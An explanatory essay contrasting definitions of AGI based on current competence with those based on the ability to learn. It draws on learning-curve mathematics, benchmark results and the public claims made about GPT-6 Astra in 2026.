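# Learning Ability or Acquired Competence: Two Ways of Defining AGI

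## Performing a task and learning a task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike a chess program or a spam filter, which does one thing. Companies, researchers and journalists disagree about what qualifies, and much of the disagreement comes down to two definitions. Under the competence definition, AGI is a system that already performs most human tasks, or most paid work, at a human standard. Under the learning definition, AGI is a system that can learn any task a human can, with about as much time and experience as a human needs.

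The ability to perform a task and the ability to learn it are hard to tell apart in people, because competent adults became competent by learning. A machine can have one without the other. Suppose two systems are tested on a list of 100 jobs, such as bookkeeping, video editing and hospital administration. System A does 90 of the jobs as well as a competent worker on its first day but never gets better at any of them. System B does only 5 that well on its first day, but with ordinary instruction and feedback it can reach the same standard in any job on the list within six months.

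| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done to standard on the first day | 90 | 5 |
| Jobs done to standard after six months' practice in each | 90 | 100 |
| AGI on the first day, under the competence definition? | Yes | No |
| AGI on the first day, under the learning definition? | No | Yes, if people also need about six months |

An employer who needs a bookkeeper on Monday would want A. An employer whose books follow unwritten house rules may do better with B, after a bad first few months. If a 101st job appears that did not exist when the list was made, A's record is at best a hint of how well it will do there, and it will not improve after the first day. B's record is a reason to expect it to become competent within half a year.

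### The learning curve

Write p(n) for performance at one task after n hours of experience in it. The graph of p(n) is the learning curve for that task, and the idea is much older than computing. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, traces it from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured in 1885 how people forget memorised material, to the engineer Theodore Wright, who noticed in 1936 that each doubling of the number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction. The commonest curve climbs quickly and then flattens:

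p(n) = L − (L − p(0)) · e^(−γn)

Here p(0) is performance at the start, L is the level at which improvement stops, and γ (gamma) is the rate of learning. The larger γ is, the faster performance moves from p(0) toward L.

Suppose assessors score a job from 0 to 100 and put a competent worker at 80. A cannot do the job, and its curve stays flat at 60, so its γ is zero. B starts at 20. If B's limit is 95 and it reaches 80 after 1,000 hours, roughly six months of full-time work, its γ is about 0.0016 per hour. B overtakes A a little before hour 500 and takes roughly another 500 hours to go from 60 to 80.

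The competence definition concerns one point on each curve, the height p(0), taken across the whole list of tasks. The learning definition concerns a distance along the bottom of the graph: the number of hours, n*, at which the curve first reaches the standard s. For a learner who starts below the standard, on the curve above,

n* = (1/γ) · ln[(L − p(0)) / (L − s)]

and the formula has an answer only if L is higher than s. The result then has to go beside a person's. If human newcomers need 800 hours, B's 1,000 is about as much. If they need 80, B takes more than twelve times as long and fails the learning definition in that job, even though it ends up competent. How far above the human figure a system may go, the words "about as much" leave open. Notice too that p(0) appears inside the formula: a system that already knows most of a job will reach the standard soon, however poor a learner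 it is.

Hours are an awkward unit for machines because a program can run day and night in thousands of copies and get years of practice in a weekend. For machines, n must therefore measure experience in the task rather than elapsed time. Researchers often use a more precise unit. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, counts actions and takes its human baseline from people meeting each environment for the first time. Performance at hour zero, p(0), also reflects what was learned before the job began, including a new bookkeeper's years of schooling and ordinary life or a language model's training.

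Different jobs produce different learning curves, regardless of who is learning. Novikov models a job as a set of situations and the level of learning as the probability that the learner has already mastered the next one. If a job consists of 200 equally common situations, and one encounter is enough to master each, then after 200 encounters the learner can handle about 63% of what comes up, and after 600 about 95%. If a few situations make up most of the work and the rest are rare, as a tax audit is for a bookkeeper, the curve rises quickly at first and then slowly for a long time. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on the environment and only secondarily on the learner. If so, the hours a system spends learning a job mean little unless they are compared with the hours a person spends learning the same job.

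The model assumes that mastering one situation never helps with another, an important limitation that Novikov acknowledges. Human workers generalise, so they don't have to meet all 200 situations one by one, and a machine that learned strictly case by case would have trouble keeping up with them.

### Training, weights and the context window

Most of the argument over the two definitions concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model is made up largely of numbers called weights, which determine how strongly each unit in its network influences the others. The weights start out random. In the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and software adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the next one slightly better.

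In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, something scores the result, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method needs results that a developer can check, preferably cheaply and many times. Code either passes its tests or fails them, and a game of Go has a winner. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such cases with a proposed battery material, which a laboratory may have to synthesise and measure, and a legal analysis, which a qualified lawyer may have to read. Developers therefore build practice environments where results are easy to check. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel described a supply chain of companies that build these environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or making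 financial models in Excel. All this training raises p(0) on the learning curve for the tasks practised.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. This practice was still standard in October 2026, when Google Research's *The sleep framework* described deployed models as largely static, with a fixed knowledge cutoff. In the textbook case, as Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues explain in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, every copy of the model assigns the same probabilities to the possible answers when given the same input, for any user on any day. They add that this is becoming less true as companies attach memory features to their models.

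After release, the model can take in new information only through its context window, the limited amount of text or other input it can consider at one time. The window holds the user's instructions, any documents supplied, and the conversation so far. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Transformer, several models have windows of one to two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

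### Learning after release

In-context learning is improvement that comes from what is in a model's context window, while its weights stay unchanged. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could often do a new task when given a few worked examples in its input. Patel (2025) describes co-writing essays with a language model whose first several paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote one from scratch and showed the model the result, its next suggestions were good, but the model had lost all of this improvement by the end of the session.

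Gou and colleagues measured both the improvement and the loss on 749 software-engineering tasks. Their model passed 5.3% of the tasks at the first try, and 76.4% with a record of its earlier attempts at the same task in the context window. Without the record, it performs as it did at first, because its weights have not changed. The rise is less impressive than it looks, because each task's record included a successful attempt at that task, so the model was closer to recalling a solution than to learning a general skill. The same loss occurs in any other use of a frozen model. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model re-reads what the user has supplied on every request, and the system discards it when the request ends.

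Continual learning is a larger achievement: improving from a sequence of experiences while keeping what was learned before, by whatever mechanism. The CLE Team, in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), write one step of it as an update

(θ, s) + e → (θ′, s′)

where θ stands for the weights, s for anything the system stores outside them, such as notes or saved procedures, and e for the new experience. When the weights are frozen the step becomes (θ, s) + e → (θ, s′), and the system learns only in so far as its stored material improves and finds its way back into the context window at the right moment. The formula is neutral between the two routes, and so is the learning definition of AGI: if B reached a competent standard through excellent notes, it would qualify.

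The condition about keeping what was learned before excludes some systems that would pass the six-month test. A version of B might master bookkeeping, move to video editing, and then be unable to keep books. It could still reach the standard in any one job on the list, so it would pass the test, but it would not be a continual learner, and few people would say that it learned as humans do.

On-the-job learning is a model's continual learning, after release, from the feedback and circumstances of actual work. Patel's example is a hired video editor who after six months understands his preferences, his channel and what works for his audience. A developer could not have trained a model on that knowledge beforehand, because it concerns one employer and much of it exists only in his reactions to drafts. Patel wrote that current models leave the user "stuck with the abilities you get out of the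 box", a complaint that became the centre of the 2025 argument for defining AGI by learning.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example, attempt or piece of feedback. It distinguishes a learner that can merely improve from one that improves at a human pace. Reinforcement learning has long had poor sample efficiency. On the same software tasks, Gou and colleagues compared a standard reinforcement-learning method with their own, which let the model learn in context from its own attempts and then transferred the gains into the weights. Their method reached 51.4%, while reinforcement learning reached 17.7% with 9.6 times as many attempts. A tenfold difference hardly matters when attempts are easy to generate, as in simulated games, but it matters a great deal when each attempt takes an hour of a lawyer's time, or when an editor's employer will comment on perhaps three drafts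 a week.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, argued that human learning at work may resemble reinforcement learning: people notice that something went well or badly, and adjust. On that view, machines lag behind people in two measurable ways, sample efficiency and the ability to judge their own results reliably, and both are improving. Patel thinks the difference is more fundamental. For the learning definition, this disagreement is secondary, because a machine that could learn a task in as few hours as a person would meet the definition whoever was right.

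### What turns on the choice

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser wrote the same month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but still lacks faculties that other definitions require.

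People who disagree in this way may agree on every fact about the model. A system like A is AGI today under the competence definition but may be years from it under the learning definition. Most tests report something close to p(0), so their scores can hide the difference. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) warns that a strong system can score well without learning anything, while a weaker one can improve with experience and still score lower.

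Real models are less clear-cut than A. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system gets no instructions and has to discover both the goal and the rules, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. So in small, unfamiliar environments, a current model can learn in no more actions than a typical person needs. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Jobs like those on B's list also take much longer to learn. A person learns one over months of working days, building each day on what they retained from earlier ones.

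## Defining AGI by what a system can already do

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is the best-known version of the competence definition. In 2026 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, issued new principles that put less weight on AGI, as heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported. Critics still hold OpenAI to the Charter's wording.

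To use this definition as a test, someone would have to decide which tasks count as work, what share of them is "most", which humans the system has to outperform, how reliable and cheap it must be, and on what date to draw up the list of tasks. Any of these decisions can change whether the same system counts as AGI.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind made some of these decisions openly in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine existing definitions and replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its rows are levels of performance. An Emerging system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, a Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. Its columns separate narrow systems, which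 handle one clearly scoped set of tasks, from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The group rated AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as narrow and Superhuman. It rated ChatGPT, as of September 2023, as Emerging AGI because it wrote short essays competently but did most things less well. The group thought that Competent AGI came closest to what most earlier definitions had meant, and placed the Charter's threshold two levels higher, at Exceptional.

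Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who restate the grid in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), object that its two columns make breadth a yes-or-no matter, and propose five levels of breadth instead. The general column also includes the ability to learn new skills, which matters more for the choice between competence and learning. Morris and colleagues consider this ability essential because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every use. Their grid for rating competence therefore includes a learning condition, though they leave open whether a system that failed only that condition would fail the whole level.

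### Which tasks, and what share of them

The Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues point out that some things that take intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, though they concede that their economic value may show up indirectly, for instance in book sales. Their own list leaves out physical tasks. The Charter's wording covers physical work such as plumbing, but they take OpenAI's closing of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include such work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, reject money as a measure of AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent.

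Even people who agree that paid work is the right list of tasks can disagree about how to count it. Suppose an economy has ten kinds of work, and a system outperforms people at six of them.

| Kind of work | Yearly wages ($ billion) | Does the system outperform people? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | 5 | Yes |
| Data entry | 10 | Yes |
| Translation | 10 | Yes |
| Copywriting | 20 | Yes |
| Answering customers' emails | 35 | Yes |
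| Bookkeeping | 40 | Yes |
| Management | 50 | No |
| Teaching | 130 | No |
| Building | 140 | No |
| Nursing | 160 | No |

The system outperforms people at 60% of the kinds of work on the list, so it is AGI if every kind counts equally. If the kinds are weighted by wages, it outperforms people at only 20% of the work ($120 billion out of $600 billion) and falls far short. The two weightings still give different results if building and nursing are excluded as physical work, because the system then outperforms people at six of the eight remaining kinds but at only 40% of the work by wages.

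When every task counts equally, the result depends on how finely the list divides the work. If teaching were split into ten entries, one for each school subject, the list would grow to 19 and the system's share would drop to 32%, although neither the system nor the economy had changed. Weighting tasks by wages avoids this problem, but it gives no weight to unpaid work such as raising one's own children, and it gives an hour of a banker's time more weight than an hour of a nurse's. The Charter's phrase fits either method, since "economically valuable" may set the weights or may only determine which tasks belong on the list.

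"Most" naturally means more than half. Morris and colleagues write that a system passing the majority of a future AGI benchmark would have the corresponding level for practical purposes, but a few lines later they say they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. They decline to give a figure. If the threshold were 90%, the system in the table would fail by either count.

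### Which human, how reliably, and at what price

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, because it is easy to translate Finnish better than people who don't know it. A system's English prose is therefore compared with that of fluent, literate people. This rule makes sense for each task separately, but no one person reaches the median of skilled adults at most tasks. A good bookkeeper does not also match the median skilled translator, copywriter and manager. A system that met this standard would match the skills of a workforce rather than those of any one worker. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related point in 2025 when he said that a human being is not an AGI.

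The Charter is silent on reliability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI companies, builds it into his own definition, which asks for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. How much unreliability an employer can tolerate depends largely on how hard mistakes are to find. Suppose a person charges h for a job. A machine attempts it for c, someone spends k on checking the result, the attempt is right with probability q, and when it is wrong the person does the job after all. Trying the machine first then costs on average

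c + k + (1 − q) · h

which is less than h only if c + k is less than q · h. Take a $40 job, a machine that costs $2 an attempt, and a success rate of 70%. If checking costs $10, the average comes to $24 and the machine is a bargain. If checking costs $30, because the checker must redo most of the reasoning, the average is $44 and the employer does better to leave the machine alone. Success rate and price per attempt are the same in both cases.

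Most definitions leave out cost. Hendrycks and colleagues do so deliberately, and reserve the term "Replacement AI" for a more distant system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. OpenAI's word "outperform" could include cost or refer only to quality. Whether a definition includes cost matters in practice, because a system that did better legal work than a lawyer at ten times the fee would be a remarkable scientific result but would change the legal profession little.

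### The case that AGI has already arrived

Some people concluded early that generality was enough for a system to count as AGI. In their 2023 Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that the language models of that year were the first true examples of AGI. Agüera y Arcas still thinks so. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. Morris and colleagues had replied to the 2023 essay that performance needs to be measured as well as breadth, since a system that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct has not yet made much progress in it.

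Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered that objection in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in *Nature* in February 2026, with more than two years of further progress to point to. The four scholars, two of them philosophers, begin with an informal competence definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, and then remove conditions they regard as unfair. They argue that AGI need not be perfect, since no person is, and need not master every field, resemble a human brain or be superhuman. People infer that others understand from conversation and from the problems they solve, and Chen and colleagues want the same kind of evidence to count for machines.

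They arrange that evidence in three tiers, which Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises:

- At the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. In an experiment at the same university in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently in creative and practical matters.
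- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries, as very few people ever do.

Chen and colleagues held that the leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that this was enough because nobody asks that much of a person before crediting them with general intelligence. AI systems have since made some progress on the third tier. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports OpenAI's account that an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra produced the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. The Society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several.

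Chen and colleagues' commentary responds to the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. It argues that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who needed a single year. Elisa Freschi quotes this passage in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The comparison is a sound defence of the competence definition, because two players of equal strength today are equally competent, however long each took to get there. But both chess masters can also study their next opponent and improve, while a model with frozen weights can do so only with the help of saved notes. Chen and colleagues have therefore answered an objection about how the model reached its present level, but not the question of whether it can improve further. Johnson also reports their complaint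 that industry leaders demand "instant learning", which nobody expects of a person. The learning definition requires only learning at about a human pace.

Published replies have mostly attacked the reliance on behaviour. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, also in *Nature*, argues that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes, because engineers designed the models and know that they work by statistically predicting text. On this view, that principle explains the models' output without appealing to intelligence, and no such rival explanation exists for humans. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, offers an older counterexample, in which a large enough look-up table, listing a good answer to every possible input, would pass any typed test but have no intelligence.

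Both objections are to calling the models intelligent, so they do little against a definition that, like that of Morris and colleagues, deliberately concerns capabilities and ignores the processes behind them. An employer who needs accurate books has little reason to care whether a look-up table kept them. Maudlin's example does not favour the learning definition either, though it may seem to at first. A table of answers to a fixed list of tasks would fail at a new task, but a table that listed a good reply to every possible history of instruction would imitate a learner too.

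Two other critics objected that the argument changes its terms. Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, observed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans, which in effect removes some of those tasks. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms were interchangeable. Someone could grant that the models have general intelligence and still deny that they outperform skilled people at most work, which is what the Charter requires.

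### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left it to users to decide whether the model met the definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's AGI threshold. This is a prediction about people's opinions, so it could come true without anyone measuring what the models can do.

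The interviewer also asked Brockman whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously. He replied that what matters is that the system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, and that whether its memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of notes is a detail. This is a surprising answer from the president of the company that wrote the Charter, because it makes learning part of what he expects of "a real AI". He still has to show that notes are good enough, and he offered no measurement, only his impression that short contexts with a scratchpad go "unreasonably far".

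Jensen Huang's post had a commercial setting. The Next Web (2026) reported that Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that he went on to mention the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI trained the model. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). If AGI had arrived by then, Astra's abilities cannot have brought it about. Gary Marcus called the September post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*).

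Other critics judged the claims by their own definitions. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but a system could meet the Charter's definition, which covers most work, while failing at many things that children find easy. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney instead used the Charter, telling the same publication that the claims have serious flaws under OpenAI's own definitions.

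The AGI Society went furthest towards checking Astra against proposed tests, using a long list that ran from Turing's imitation game to the Nilsson Employment Test, which concerns the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do. For some of the older tests it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra directly on others. One of the newer proposals is a set of ten tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

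Tests of work done on a computer come closest to the Charter's definition. OpenAI's own figures for Astra, collected by the AGI Society, were 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Astra scored much higher, 97.6%, on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so its overall score would be higher on a task list with more mathematics. If "most" in the Charter means more than half, Astra passes three of the four work tests. But the scores measure how much of each test Astra got right, not how a skilled office worker would have done on the same tasks. Astra is faster and more accurate on OSWorld than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes for each task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

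### Learning as one ability among ten

Other definitions are based on the mental abilities people use in their jobs, rather than on the jobs themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists have built from a century of human test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The comparison is with an individual adult, and they explicitly exclude the combined expertise of all educated people.

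| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is where learning after release belongs. The total more than doubled between the two models while this row stayed at zero. The 10 points divide into three kinds of test, all with a delay between hearing something and needing it:

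- Associative memory carries 4 points. The system might have to name a person it met yesterday, keep to a user's preferences without a reminder, or format a balance sheet to a standard that came up earlier in the week.
- Meaningful memory carries 3. It must recall the gist of things, such as the ending of a novel draft from the day before or the main conflict in a film from last weekend.
- Verbatim memory carries the remaining 3, for exact recall of an address, a grocery list or the layout of a design.

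A well-educated adult would manage nearly all of these tasks, perhaps with some trouble with the exact wording. But the tasks test whether a system remembers something days after it came up once. Only the balance sheet task resembles learning a job, and even its standard can be explained in one discussion. A system could score all 10 points without ever getting better at bookkeeping through practice. The closest test of improvement from feedback is a card-sorting task, in which the subject must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It is worth one point, under on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 scored zero on it as well.

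Hendrycks and colleagues blame "capability contortions", in which a strong ability covers for a missing one, for the fact that everyday users don't notice this gap in memory. Users paste an entire codebase or weeks of correspondence into a large context window, and the model behaves as if it remembered them. They consider this inefficient, expensive and liable to overload the model's attention, and they expect it to fail once a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated material. Current window sizes roughly support that expectation. A window of two million tokens holds about one and a half million words, which a person reading at 250 words a minute would finish in 100 hours. That is perhaps a few weeks of a text-heavy job, and less if the job involves images or video. The other common workaround is to search a store of documents, but they argue that retrieving facts from a database is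 no substitute for a memory that changes with experience.

A workaround that succeeds arguably counts as an ability, especially under a definition based on capabilities rather than processes. The tests allow for this because they measure only what a system can do after a delay. A current product that saves notes between sessions would probably score above zero on several of them. Nobody seems to have published such a result, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The zero is therefore best read as a finding about 2025 models under the testing conditions used.

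A Google DeepMind group that includes Morris and Shane Legg, another co-author of the levels grid, has since proposed a different scheme in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It also lists ten faculties, but separates learning from memory. Learning covers updating what the system knows and acquiring new knowledge and skills, including by practice, by watching others and from reward and punishment. Memory covers keeping what was learned, so a system that takes something in and later loses it has failed at memory. The group adds that robust behaviour requires learning and retaining new skills over time. It has published no scores for any model, and counts learning among the areas where good tests are scarcest.

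Burnell and colleagues would report each faculty separately instead of adding them up. They would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report what percentage of them the system beats in each faculty. In their view, a system that lags behind people in any one faculty has not matched the generality of human intelligence. They write that a system above the median in all ten matches at least half of the sample, but this understates how demanding the test is. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in every one. The true share is larger because human abilities tend to rise and fall together, but it must be well under half, so most people would not match the generality of human intelligence by this test.

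Whether a system must be able to learn depends on how its scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten scores, each between 0 and 10. A system that scores 0 on memory storage and 10 on everything else totals 90, as does a system that scores 9 on everything. If the pass mark is 100, both fail, and learning is required along with everything else. If it is 90, both pass, and a system can do without learning if it is good enough at the rest. A rule based on the lowest score would separate the two systems, because their minimums are 0 and 9.

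Hendrycks and colleagues set the mark for AGI at 100 points. They warn that a system with 90 points and none for memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that severely limits it, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores beside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts constrain its power. That comparison supports judging a system by its lowest score, but they add the scores together. Under the Charter, learning counts only to the extent that some of the paid work requires it.

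### When the list changes and the context is missing

Automation changes what work people are paid for, so if a definition of AGI weights tasks by current wages, a successful machine moves away from AGI as it spreads. Suppose that, in the economy of ten kinds of work, the machine outperforms people at six kinds. These pay $120 billion of the $600 billion in total wages, or 20%. If employers give that work to the machine, and the wages people earn from it fall to $20 billion while the other four kinds still pay $480 billion, the machine outperforms people at only 4% of the work, measured by wages.

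Fixing the list in advance avoids this, but the list goes out of date. Farm machinery could now do much of a list from 1800, when most people worked on the land, but nobody considers it generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues prefer a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. Suppose a system passes 90 of 100 tasks, then testers add 20 tasks that did not exist before and it passes 8 of them. Its pass rate falls from 90% to 82%, although it is no worse at the original tasks. To return to 90%, either the system must learn the new tasks or its developer must train and release another model. In the second case, the company has done the learning instead of the system. As long as the developer had heard about the new tasks, it could keep the score above the threshold indefinitely by releasing models often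 enough, and customers would notice little difference from a system that learned by itself.

The other weakness is that benchmark tasks normally come with instructions, files and a definite idea of a correct answer. Axios lists drafting a tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages, among OpenAI's demonstrations for Astra. Whoever sets that task has already found the form and chosen the job, and the tax rules are public. A new bookkeeper, by contrast, has to find out which supplier always sends invoices late and which of the owner's expenses are really private. In terms of the learning curve, the benchmark measures p(0) after the test-maker has written much of the first few months' learning into the question, so the score overstates how the system would do on its first day in a real job.

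This matters less than it used to, because agents can now look up information themselves. Brockman describes Astra's ability to operate ordinary software through the screen as close to a universal connector, which opens up programs that AI systems previously could not reach. An agent with access to the old ledgers and the owner's emails might work out for itself which supplier ignores deadlines. It cannot look up what nobody wrote down, such as why the owner frowned at last month's report. Burnell and colleagues therefore insist that tests of mental abilities are no substitute for trying a system on the actual workflow before deploying it. Morris and colleagues gave an early example of the gap between test results and practical use. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its pictures, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could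 not write the instructions that brought out its best work. How well a score on OSWorld or AutomationBench predicts performance in a given job therefore depends on how much of the information the job requires is recorded, and on whether the system has permission to read it.

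## Defining AGI by what a system can learn

The learning definition of AGI is based on the ability to learn a job, rather than the skill that comes after a few years of doing it. For example, a new bookkeeper who does not know why the owner frowned at last month's report can usually find out by asking, guessing, and seeing what happens next month. Many people took up this idea in 2025, but Alan Turing had proposed something close to it in 1950.

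### Turing's child and Chollet's efficiency

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the imitation game, Turing suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that something with so little mechanism would be easy to program. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. The learning definition's condition on time and experience is a later form of this assumption.

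In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over some range of tasks. This measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard it is to generalise to the new tasks. Chollet treats skill as only the output of learning, arguing that with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, a developer could produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that hardly generalises.

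Chen and colleagues compare two equally strong chess masters, one of whom took ten times as long to reach that level, and argue that how a skill was acquired does not matter. For Chollet it is essential, and the master who learned faster is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. That seems right, since most people would call someone intelligent who learned slowly but now reasons well. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical worry that the ARC-AGI tests use one class of abstract puzzle, so a high score may show little more than an aptitude for such puzzles.

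Chollet's measure also has no threshold for AGI. Under the learning definition, a system is AGI if it learns at roughly a human's pace on the tasks that humans can learn.

### The arguments of 2025

Patel wrote his June 2025 essay after spending, by his estimate, more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying automatic transcripts and picking clips to post. He rated the models five out of ten at this work and kept hiring people, because people improve. His editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their job.

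To show how little a user can teach a model, Patel imagines a saxophone lesson in which the teacher sends the pupil away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without practicing. When that fails, the teacher improves the notes and sends for another pupil, but nobody would learn the saxophone this way.

The comparison fits skills that are hard to put into words, like breath control, better than it fits a firm's unwritten rules about invoices, which someone might be able to write down on a page after noticing them. A language model also differs from a beginner because it has read a great deal about most jobs before it sees the notes. Patel accepts that written summaries work better in programming, where most of what matters is text. Even there, he found that a coding assistant often reversed an improvement they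 had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

Sam Altman also complained to reporters in August, before OpenAI released GPT-5, that the model does not keep learning from what it encounters after release. According to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*, he said that continuous learning "feels like it should be part of AGI". Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* quotes him at greater length, calling GPT-5 "generally intelligent" but saying that it still lacks something important, or many important things, of which learning is "one big one". In Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025), learning and improving on its own is likely "a key component" of AGI. Altman made learning one of several conditions for AGI without listing the others.

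Journalists paired his remark with definitions of AGI based on competence. Fortune (2025) quoted the Charter, while Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*, explained AGI as performance at or above human level in all cognitive tasks. Neither definition mentions learning, so a model that could not learn might still meet either one, but a reader could easily conclude that GPT-5 failed them because it could not learn.

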